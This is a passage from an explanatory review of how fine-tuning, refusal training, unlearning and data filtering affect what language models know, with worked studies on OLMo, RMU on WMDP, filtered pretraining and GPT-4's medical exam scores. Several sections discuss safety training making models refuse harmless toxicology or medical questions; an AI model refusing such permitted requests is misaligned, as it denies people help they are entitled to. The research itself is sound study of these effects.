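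The timing fits this account. Changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of examples per step moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100 in the first transformer. In every case, the network had learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by that point. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, which the equation doesn't predict.

Recovery is only partial, because nothing reverses the changes specific to each fact. The researchers checked this by removing the shared part of the update at every training step. This prevented the collapse, but recall of the old facts ended at 45%, no better than the 51% reached when the collapse was allowed to happen. A sharp drop in scores can therefore be mostly harmless, and lasting damage can build up without one.

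### The same effect in a pretrained language model

The transformers were trained only on invented biographies, in data designed to produce the effect. Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights that was trained on real text. They tracked 422 general facts, such as who makes a product or which country a person is a citizen of. The model recalled 87% of them under a strict test in which its top choice had to be the first token of the answer.

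They fine-tuned it separately on two sets of new facts. One described invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other gave the manufacturers of real but little-known products. The tracked facts and the new facts had no answers in common.

In both runs, recall of the old facts rose slightly at first, to about 93%, because the fine-tuning texts always put an answer straight after the relation, which made the model more likely to continue with an answer. Recall then fell. It later recovered in part in the run with invented people, but in the run with real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

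The researchers attribute the difference to how much a name reveals about the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to the employer, so the model has to learn each pairing separately, and the shared shift eventually interferes. A product hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it. This explanation needs more testing because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways. If it is right, medical facts may behave more like the facts about products than those about invented people. The name of a virus or disease often hints at the kind of answer, so old medical facts could stay hidden long after a model has finished learning new ones.

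To check whether the model still stored the missing facts, the researchers compared each of the 112 weight matrices in its layers with the same matrix before fine-tuning. Any change to a matrix can be split into separate directions, ranked by strength. They removed the strongest direction from each change and tested the edited model.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after removal | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after removal |
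|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The edit also makes the model lose many of the new product facts, but it does more than undo the training. The edited model knew 34% of the product facts and recalled 88% of the old ones. When the unedited model was at the point in training where it also knew 34% of the product facts, it recalled only 73% of the old ones. Most of the old facts that fine-tuning had suppressed were evidently still in the weights. However, this result comes from a single small model, and the tracked facts were general knowledge.

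Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split using a different method. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the omitted rules but could still interpret those rules in a prompt. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

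Halving the learning rate doubled the time before the networks stopped using the omitted rules, but quadrupled the time before their internal representations decayed. Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate should therefore mostly change what a model produces rather than what it stores. Unlike Palit and colleagues' old facts, the omitted rules never came back into use, presumably because nothing in the training rewarded using them. In that respect, the grammar experiment is closer to training a model not to say something.

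### Freezing the lower layers

If fine-tuning hides facts by changing weights they depend on, a developer can try freezing some of those weights. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers of their network, including the one that turns tokens into numbers, and trained only the layers above. Their analysis suggested that disruption begins near the bottom and accumulates through the layers above. Freezing seven layers and stopping training once the network had learned more than 99% of the new answers raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

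Freezing did better than any other method tested that didn't reuse old data. Slowing changes to important weights, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had done to preserve Atari skills, reached only 13% at a similar level of new learning. But mixing 20% of the old questions into the new training gave 77%, so freezing leaves much of the lost access unrestored.

Freezing layers can also hold back new learning. In one test, a small model had to learn new concepts in ten rounds. Freezing two layers after the first round raised its final accuracy from 36% to 42%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 30%. Freezing more layers worked better when the new training mainly affected behaviour. With six layers frozen, a chat model kept nearly all its refusals through further training that otherwise removed almost all of them.

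Refusal training adds few new facts, so a developer could probably freeze several layers during it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether refusals survive later training, so their results don't show whether freezing layers would protect medical knowledge during refusal training. Even with freezing, the model's access to that knowledge may remain fragile. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found that a model's alignment with a task extended over only about the first three tokens of its answers, with or without freezing.

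Mixing old examples into fine-tuning gives only limited protection to the facts left out. In Palit and colleagues' associative memory, repeating 16 of the 128 old facts throughout fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Repeating some facts counteracts the shift that all of them share, but does little to prevent the erosion of facts that aren't repeated. If a developer mixes general medical questions into safety training, the model might therefore still be able to use its medical knowledge in general but lose individual facts about rare diseases.

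### Where post-trained models keep simple facts

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of invented facts is harsher than ordinary post-training, which uses varied examples. Du and colleagues studied models that developers had post-trained in the usual way. They located facts with causal tracing, which requires three runs of the model.

In the first run, the model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its hidden states. In the second, it reads a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". In the third, it reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with the state recorded from the true statement. They then measure how strongly the model judges the statement to be true:

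$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the replacement makes the model call the false statement true, that hidden state carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token shows which hidden states carry the information.

The maps for base models and their fully post-trained versions were nearly identical, with correlations from about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Versions with only supervised fine-tuning gave similar results, except for one correlation near zero, where the model did so badly on the statements that the method had nothing to detect.

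Post-training could erase some facts even when the correlations are high. Each map averages over many pairs of statements, up to several hundred, and the researchers set the weaker half of the scale to zero to make the maps easier to read. A map shows where a model usually stores information about a topic such as cities, so it would look much the same if post-training had erased the facts about five cities out of hundreds.

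Du and colleagues also swapped hidden states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, so its later layers could still use the old representations. The reverse often failed because the base model couldn't use representations that post-training had added. This counts against one possible cause of lost access, that the facts are still stored as before but the rest of the network can no longer decode them.

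However, the statements covered simple facts, such as which countries cities are in, how numbers compare and what Spanish words mean. One set came from the post-training data itself and included the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model also only had to judge statements true or false, which is easier than naming an enzyme unprompted. A fact about a rare virus may appear only a few times in the pretraining data, so it could be much easier to disturb.

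### Could refusal training hide expert facts?

Refusals are an extreme case of concentrated new answers, because thousands of different requests lead to much the same reply. Transformers also have normalization, so if Palit and colleagues' mechanism applies, the remaining factor is how much the questions have in common. A harmless question about how a toxin blocks nerve signals has far more in common with a dangerous request than a question about the band Oasis does. Refusal training might therefore push toxicology questions towards refusal without affecting questions about pop music. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the experiments by Zheng, Palit, Du and their colleagues trained a model on refusals and then tested its expert knowledge.

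If this mechanism is right, safety training should cause unnecessary refusals more than wrong answers. In the table of enzymes, neuraminidase ranked first because fine-tuning had raised the scores of viral enzymes. If safety training raises the scores of refusals instead, the model will refuse. An evaluator who counts refusals as errors would then record a loss of accuracy, even though the correct enzyme still ranked above every other enzyme.

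Refusal training might also lack what brought the old facts back in Palit and colleagues' study. There, the shift shrank because the network had to learn a different answer for each new person. When the right reply is always a refusal, the shared direction can produce nearly all of the required change, and the network has little left to learn that the shift would interfere with. Facts hidden this way could stay hidden until later training corrected the shift.

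However, developers usually mix harmless requests with full answers into the refusal training. This helps keep refusals from spreading, much as repeating old facts helped in the associative memory. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to reply "No idea" on chosen topics while also training it on neighbouring questions, and only about 4% of its replies to those neighbouring questions were refusals or garbled refusals. The refusal rate was higher, at 9%, for questions close to the Cod Wars.

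Only indirect tests of the hypothesis exist so far. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest one. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to refuse dangerous requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. When the safety training came first, the models refused dangerous requests at high rates but did substantially worse on general ability and factual questions. When it came second, they kept both their safety and their performance. Both sequences included safety training, so it can't be the whole cause of the decline. The researchers suspect that the refusal of dangerous requests turned into a broader reluctance to answer after the second round of refusal training.

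Their measurements give some support to that idea, which requires the two kinds of refusal to share a direction. Both moved the hidden states in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. But the result doesn't show whether the models had lost the facts or were declining to give them, and the questions tested general knowledge rather than expert knowledge.

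*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that changing or removing parts of the refusals in safety-training data made a negligible difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests. This is evidence against the idea that a concentrated block of refusal text hides many facts, because changing that text would then be expected to affect the scores. However, every version compared had safety training of some kind, and overall scores can hide damage in a single field.

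In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), trained refusals carried over well to new questions whose hidden states shared a pattern, but to only 33% of a group whose hidden states varied with the subject. This fits the hypothesis that how far refusals spread depends on what the questions have in common. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests. The hypothesis would predict this, but we would also expect it if the model had simply learned to be too cautious.

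A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same data, except that one copy's data would include refusals. The test questions would cover expert facts that the model answered reliably beforehand and that appear in neither training set. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) already uses such held-out facts to measure what a model forgets while learning new facts, though not while learning to refuse. Researchers would then count refusals separately from wrong answers and check where the correct answer ranks among the answers that aren't refusals. For example, they could ask which enzyme is deficient in phenylketonuria. If refusals had moved above the correct enzyme but no other enzyme had, the model would still have the fact stored.

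## When training destroys knowledge

A fact hidden behind refusals or a shared shift is still in the weights. Suppose a tester asks a model which enzyme is deficient in phenylketonuria. A model that never learned about the disease would score the right answer, phenylalanine hydroxylase, 4 points below some enzyme that appears more often in text. Pretraining raises the right answer to 2 points above that enzyme, a gain of 6. If fine-tuning then takes away 3 points, the model answers incorrectly, but half the gain remains and should speed up relearning. The fact is erased only when all 6 points are gone, however the tester phrases the question.

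### How new training interferes with old facts

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim at old facts, but it doesn't protect them either. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) describes the ideal as keeping errors low on new and old material together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T}\big[L(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_G}\big[L(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

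Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error, $D_T$ for the new task's data and $D_G$ for the general data from pretraining. Reducing the error on $D_T$ can conflict with keeping it low on $D_G$, and developers often can't access the pretraining data. If they minimize only the error on the new task, training favors a weight change that improves the new answers even if it ruins an old one.

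A little calculus shows how the damage comes about. Training on a new example $b$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_b$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_b$ is the direction in which the error on $b$ rises fastest. The error on an old fact $a$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\, g_a^\top g_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_b^\top H_a\, g_b$$

where $H_a$ describes how sharply the error on $a$ curves upwards as the weights move. The product $g_a^\top g_b$ is positive when both facts need similar weight changes, so that learning one helps the other, and negative when they need opposite changes. For a fact the model knows well, $g_a$ is close to zero and this part almost vanishes. That leaves the curvature, which does harm in nearly any direction. One step does very little, but fine-tuning can take thousands, and each old fact accumulates its own errors. This would produce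 slow erosion like that in Palit and colleagues' networks.

A large fall in scores is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning cut general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points, but the losses were in abilities such as following instructions and handling several languages. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% on mathematics but failed to put its answers in the requested format, so it may not have lost any knowledge.

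### Are rare facts more exposed?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect models to lose specialist facts first. Suppose fine-tuning changes each correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 9% of facts with a 2-point lead would fall behind, but practically none with an 8-point lead. Models recall rare facts less reliably even before fine-tuning, so those facts probably have smaller leads. New training data is also more likely to repeat common facts by chance. For example, text about health mentions insulin far more often than tetrahydrobiopterin.

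O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the premise in *Deep Ignorance*. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of a model's training documents. That would explain why such knowledge is easy to leave out of a model, but it wouldn't show whether the knowledge fades faster than other knowledge once learned.

Extra exposure may not always protect what a model has learned. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites a finding that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to weight changes. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B's scores fell in all 14 subject categories after fine-tuning on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They fell by 12% in engineering, 3.7% in law, 1.1% in health and 0.4% in biology. Scores in engineering, chemistry and physics also fell most in a Qwen model. This pattern looks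 more like damage to calculation than a general loss of specialist facts.

A model's average score in a subject can't show whether it loses rare facts first, because a biology exam, for example, consists mostly of textbook material. None of these studies sorted facts by how often they appeared in pretraining and then compared the losses. The claim that rare facts are lost first is therefore unproven, but it is plausible enough to justify testing them separately.

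### Smaller steps do less damage

Developers can limit interference by choosing a low learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on two specialist tasks. In MedCalc, the model reads a patient note and gives a clinical value, such as a stroke-risk score. In ESCI, it judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. The researchers measured general ability by averaging scores on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following.

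With a learning rate of 0.000001, the models lost much less general ability than with higher rates, and in most cases learned the new task about as well. Many earlier studies that reported severe losses had used rates 5 or 20 times higher. Some of the loss attributed to specialist training may therefore come from learning rates that were higher than necessary.

The study also derives a limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the rise in error on text that the model already handled well satisfies

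$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each update to the model's predictions, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate makes $\lambda$ smaller. The curvature term above gives a rough idea why this helps: halving the learning rate quarters the curvature damage per step but requires about twice as many steps, so the total roughly halves. However, $k_1\Delta$ doesn't depend on the step size, so even tiny steps don't guarantee that a model keeps everything. In the experiments, too, small steps didn't always prevent the loss.

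The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend mainly on hard tokens, those to which the model gave a low probability. When the ESCI training data contained only the final label and no reasoning, there were fewer hard tokens, and a learning rate five times higher did about as well. Across three models, giving hard tokens less weight in MedCalc training raised average general ability from 69% to 72% but lowered accuracy on MedCalc from 53% to 50%. No method the researchers tested removed the trade-off completely.

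The source of the training text also matters, as with the human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. Outside safety training, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on text generated by language models harmed performance on other tasks less than fine-tuning on the reference answers did, apparently because the generated text was more predictable to the model being trained.

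Small steps and familiar wording may protect expert knowledge during safety training, although Lin, Wang and colleagues studied domain training, and their measure of general ability didn't test specialist facts. The best reason to expect their result to apply here is Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, in which a lower learning rate delayed the decay of stored rules much more than it delayed the change in behaviour.

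### Removing knowledge on purpose

Safety training normally aims to change what a model does, and any lost knowledge is a side effect. Unlearning, by contrast, is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for unlearning and a method for doing it. The final version of the test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without including the most sensitive information.

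Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses two collections of text. The "forget" collection contains the research papers behind the biosecurity questions and passages about offensive hacking. The "retain" collection contains Wikipedia articles. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

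where $n$ is the number of tokens in a text, $h(t)$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the same hidden state in an untouched copy of the model. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ is a large number. On dangerous text, training therefore pushes every hidden state towards the same oversized, meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. On Wikipedia text, it keeps hidden states where they were, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters. Only three layers change. Nothing in the formula measures whether a fact has left the weights.

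Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and tested them on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after | Mixtral-8x7B, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biosecurity (target) | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
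| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Unlearning removed almost all introductory virology knowledge but little college biology. After the correction for guessing, Zephyr's score on virology questions that a medical student might have to answer fell from 37% to 1%, and Yi's fell from 43% to 0%. Yet Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped by only one point, because virology is one of 57 subjects. Older unlearning methods did more damage overall. One cut Zephyr's MMLU score to 40.7% while leaving it with 50.2% on the biosecurity questions.

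The damage to neighbouring subjects probably comes from the choice of texts. A harmless question about how a virus enters a cell resembles the papers in the forget collection, and the general Wikipedia articles in the retain collection do little to preserve the model's ability to answer it. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the two collections differed clearly. When they were similar, the model could relearn what it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage.

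Researchers still use this test. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, evaluates a newer unlearning method on WMDP and uses MMLU to measure the knowledge the model should keep. If a study reports only the overall MMLU score, a reader can't tell whether the model kept its knowledge of virology.

Immediately after unlearning, the target knowledge seemed to be gone. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the answers from the models' hidden states, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But later tests, which O'Brien and colleagues review, found that modest further training brings back much of what such methods seem to remove. This suggests that the knowledge had mostly become unreachable rather than erased. The same may be true of the lost virology knowledge, but that is little help to someone who has to use the model without further training.

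### Never teaching it

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining instead of trying to remove it later. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them.

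| Model | Target knowledge, multiple choice | Target knowledge, no options shown | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the options weren't shown, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, so guessing would still score 25%. The filtered models did little or no better than that, and their general scores barely changed.

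O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions and excluded virology because it overlapped too much with the target, so their scores don't show that ordinary virology survived. The word list is concerning because it includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". In one check, 56% of the documents it flagged weren't about the target topics. A model trained this way could be missing a good deal of legitimate medicine, and the published scores wouldn't show it.

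Filtering training data more finely does less damage to related knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a web page about hospital budgets could lose a passage on drug doses and keep the rest. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, token filtering preserved more ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

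Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one of them based on the US licensing exam, with no noticeable loss in biology or other retained subjects. Their free-text answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. But these models are small, and a weak model has little specialist knowledge to lose in the retained subjects. Rathi and Radford also counted virology as medicine, so their test again can't show whether a filter can spare it.

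Some fields may be impossible to separate cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an unresolved case, and leaves open whether filtering one field can substantially affect another. A model may also infer some of the missing knowledge from related text that passes the filter.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to erase knowledge without finding every relevant document. Ordinary language models don't keep each subject in a separate set of weights, so the developer tries to steer dangerous material into a chosen set during pretraining, then removes those weights. Earlier work on similar methods succeeded even when researchers had identified only half of the harmful samples. Someone still has to decide which virology papers count as harmful.

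### What true absence looks like

A filtered model is the closest thing researchers have to $M_0$, the model that never learned a given fact. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models have the same design and amount of training, so differences between them should come mainly from the text that was filtered out. Comparing the two shows how well a model can score on a test without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

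On the full set of biosecurity questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the stricter filter scored 39.9%. After correcting for guessing, the estimated share of answers known is 37% for the unfiltered model and 20% for the filtered one. But the filtered model did no better than chance without the answer options, so most of that 20% is probably educated guessing. Such guessing is easy on these questions, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For a model of this kind, a score of about 40% is therefore a better baseline for no knowledge than the 25% expected from random guessing.

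Giving a model new information can also help distinguish ignorance from suppression. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, then gave the models under test each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well because they could use information about a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden states on dangerous text much as RMU does, often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. They also scored lower than the filtered models on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. A score below that of an ignorant model suggests that something is interfering with how the model processes the question.

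The difference is clearest in relearning. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of training on biology papers related to the target, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change their scores on the target knowledge, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover. If a safety-trained model recovers its knowledge of virology much faster than a matched filtered model learns it, the safety training hadn't erased that knowledge.

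Few auditors will have a matched filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for pretraining was $476,000, and commercial models are far larger. But the researchers released their filtered and unfiltered models, so an auditor can try a biosecurity test on both. If the two score about the same, the test isn't measuring the knowledge that the filter removed.

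## Does a lower exam score show lost knowledge? GPT-4 and medicine

An auditor who has no matched filtered model usually has to work from exam scores. If a model's score in medicine falls after post-training, it is tempting to conclude that safety training removed medical knowledge. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The post-trained model scores lower in the field.
2. Safety training caused the drop.
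3. The score measures what the model knows.

If any one of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-documented case for testing them. Newer models overtook it long ago, but outside researchers were able to test its base version, which is rare for a leading commercial model.

### How far GPT-4's medical scores fell

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and released versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice medical exams. The team, mostly from Microsoft, bought official practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three steps. They added public question sets, including MedQA, which imitates licensing exams, and the medical subjects in MMLU. Each version answered the questions twice, once with no examples in the prompt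 and once with five solved questions drawn at random from the same set.

| Test | Base, five examples | Released, five examples | Base, no examples | Released, no examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA, US questions, four options | 86.10% | 81.38% | 84.45% | 78.87% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 1 | 86.72% | 85.21% | 85.38% | 83.46% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 91.50% | 89.50% | 90.62% | 84.75% |
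| USMLE self-assessment, Step 3 | 85.23% | 83.52% | 85.23% | 81.25% |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 1 | 85.71% | 85.71% | 84.87% | 80.67% |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 2 | 85.00% | 83.33% | 86.67% | 81.67% |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 3 | 92.70% | 90.71% | 93.43% | 89.78% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 92.65% | 93.75% | 93.75% | 93.01% |

Nori and colleagues reported that the base model led by 3% to 5%. With five examples in the prompt, its lead on MedQA was about 60 of the 1,273 US questions. They reported 18 pairs of scores for each kind of prompt. Without examples, the base model scored higher in every pair. With five examples, the released model scored higher on professional medicine and tied on Step 1 of the sample exam.

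The examples also narrowed the gap. With all 18 pairs weighted equally, the base model's average lead fell from 3.7 points without examples to 2.5 with them. On the official USMLE material alone, it fell from 4.1 points to 1.5. Five random exam questions can't restore lost medical knowledge, so part of the gap must have had another cause, such as the released model handling the exam format less well without examples.

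Premise 1 is therefore true of GPT-4 in medicine, but not of exams in general. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the same two versions on multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects, including chemistry and wine. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining.

The two sets of results agree about medicine. OpenAI's average was flat, but scores on single exams moved a long way in both directions. The one medical exam in the comparison, a self-assessment programme for doctors, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, and this 3.2-point drop is about what Nori and colleagues found. OpenAI had the model write an explanation before each answer, whereas Nori and colleagues asked for the answer straight away, so the medical drop doesn't seem to depend on whether the model explains first. But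 this is only one exam, and scores on other exams moved by more without anyone suspecting that GPT-4 had lost or gained knowledge of those subjects.

### What else post-training changed

Premise 2 attributes the lower scores to safety training, but GPT-4's post-training also taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nori and colleagues compared the model before and after all of this training, so their data can't separate the effect of safety training from the rest. They attribute the lower scores to "safety and instruction-following" together.

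OpenAI's report describes some of the safety work. Copies of GPT-4 graded the model's replies against written rubrics, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. But OpenAI withheld details of its training data and methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of post-training was about safety.

Testing a helpful-only version on medicine could have shown whether safety training caused the drop. Safety training would be the likely cause if that version had scored like the base model, and something else in post-training would be if it had scored like the released model. Neither report includes such a test.

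The prompts differed too. Nori and colleagues gave the base model an exam paper to continue, ending with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, and reworked this into a simulated conversation for the released model. A base model's training text includes many exam papers, and it only has to supply the next letter. The released model had learned to reply to people, usually at some length, but here it had to answer with a single letter.

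Refusals probably explain little of this gap, although counting them as errors is a common problem in such comparisons. This is because the researchers raised the model's scores for the valid answer letters so much that it could hardly output anything else.

### What a one-letter answer measures

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. To pick a letter, a model must have medical knowledge and turn it into a preference for A, B, C or D in a single step. Post-training can disrupt that step while leaving the medical knowledge intact.

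A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration. The released model was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5. On the USMLE questions, answers it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar confidence were right only 55% of the time.

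Worse calibration doesn't by itself lower a score. Suppose the base model gives option $i$ a score $z_i$, and post-training changes the option's probability to

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j + b_j}}$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that makes the model more or less confident overall, and $b_i$ is a bias toward a particular letter. If every $b_i$ is zero, a larger $c$ makes the model overconfident, but the same option still comes first. A bias toward one letter can change which option comes first. If the base model gives 40% to the correct answer, C, and 35% to B, then multiplying B's odds against C by 1.2 is enough to make the model answer B. The calibration result shows that post-training changed the probabilities from which Nori and colleagues read the model's answers, but not which kind of change it made, so the cause of the drop is still unknown.

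Scores can also rise without new knowledge. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and post-training improved the score substantially. Post-training probably made the model more likely to give the true statement than the familiar one, since the base model's training data very likely already included text about old dogs learning tricks.

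A model's exam score can be misleadingly low if it fails to answer in the required format. Meditron-7B, an open medical model, had extra pretraining on medical text but no post-training to follow instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that the model gave no usable answer to about 22% of the questions in both MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. On PubMedQA, which supplies a research abstract and asks for yes, no or maybe, it gave no usable answer 99% of the time and scored 2%. Random guessing would have scored about a third. The lack of post-training lowered the model's scores, so comparing scores with and without post-training could make it look like a source of medical knowledge.

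The score could also fall without any loss of medical knowledge if the base model had seen some of the exam questions in pretraining and the chat format disrupted its recall of them. Nori and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could reproduce the text of the exam questions and found no sign of it for the USMLE material, which is behind a paywall. Their check can confirm memorization but can't rule it out. Comparing scores on public and paywalled questions is also inconclusive. With five examples, the base model's lead was larger on the public question sets (3.0 points against 1.5), but without examples it was smaller (3.5 against 4.1).

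### What better prompts recovered

In March 2023 the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step on the USMLE sample exam and saw no benefit. By November a largely overlapping team had used better prompts to raise the released model's MedQA score from 81.4% to 90.2% without changing its weights. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called Medprompt.

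Medprompt starts with a bank of training questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and the method keeps only the questions GPT-4 answered correctly. For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in the bank and puts them in the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then reasons about the new question before answering. It does this five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one.

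Adding the reasoning raised the MedQA score most, by 3.4 points. Solved examples and shuffled votes added about 2.2 points each, although these figures depend on the order in which the team added the parts. Shuffling presumably helped partly because GPT-4 tended to favour certain answer positions, which is the $b_i$ problem again. With 20 examples and 11 votes per question, the score reached 90.6%.

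The team had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of the nine sets until the end. The released model averaged 91.3% on those and 90.6% on the rest, so the prompts weren't merely tuned to questions the team had already looked at.

| Question set | Base, better simple prompt | Released, better simple prompt | Released with Medprompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
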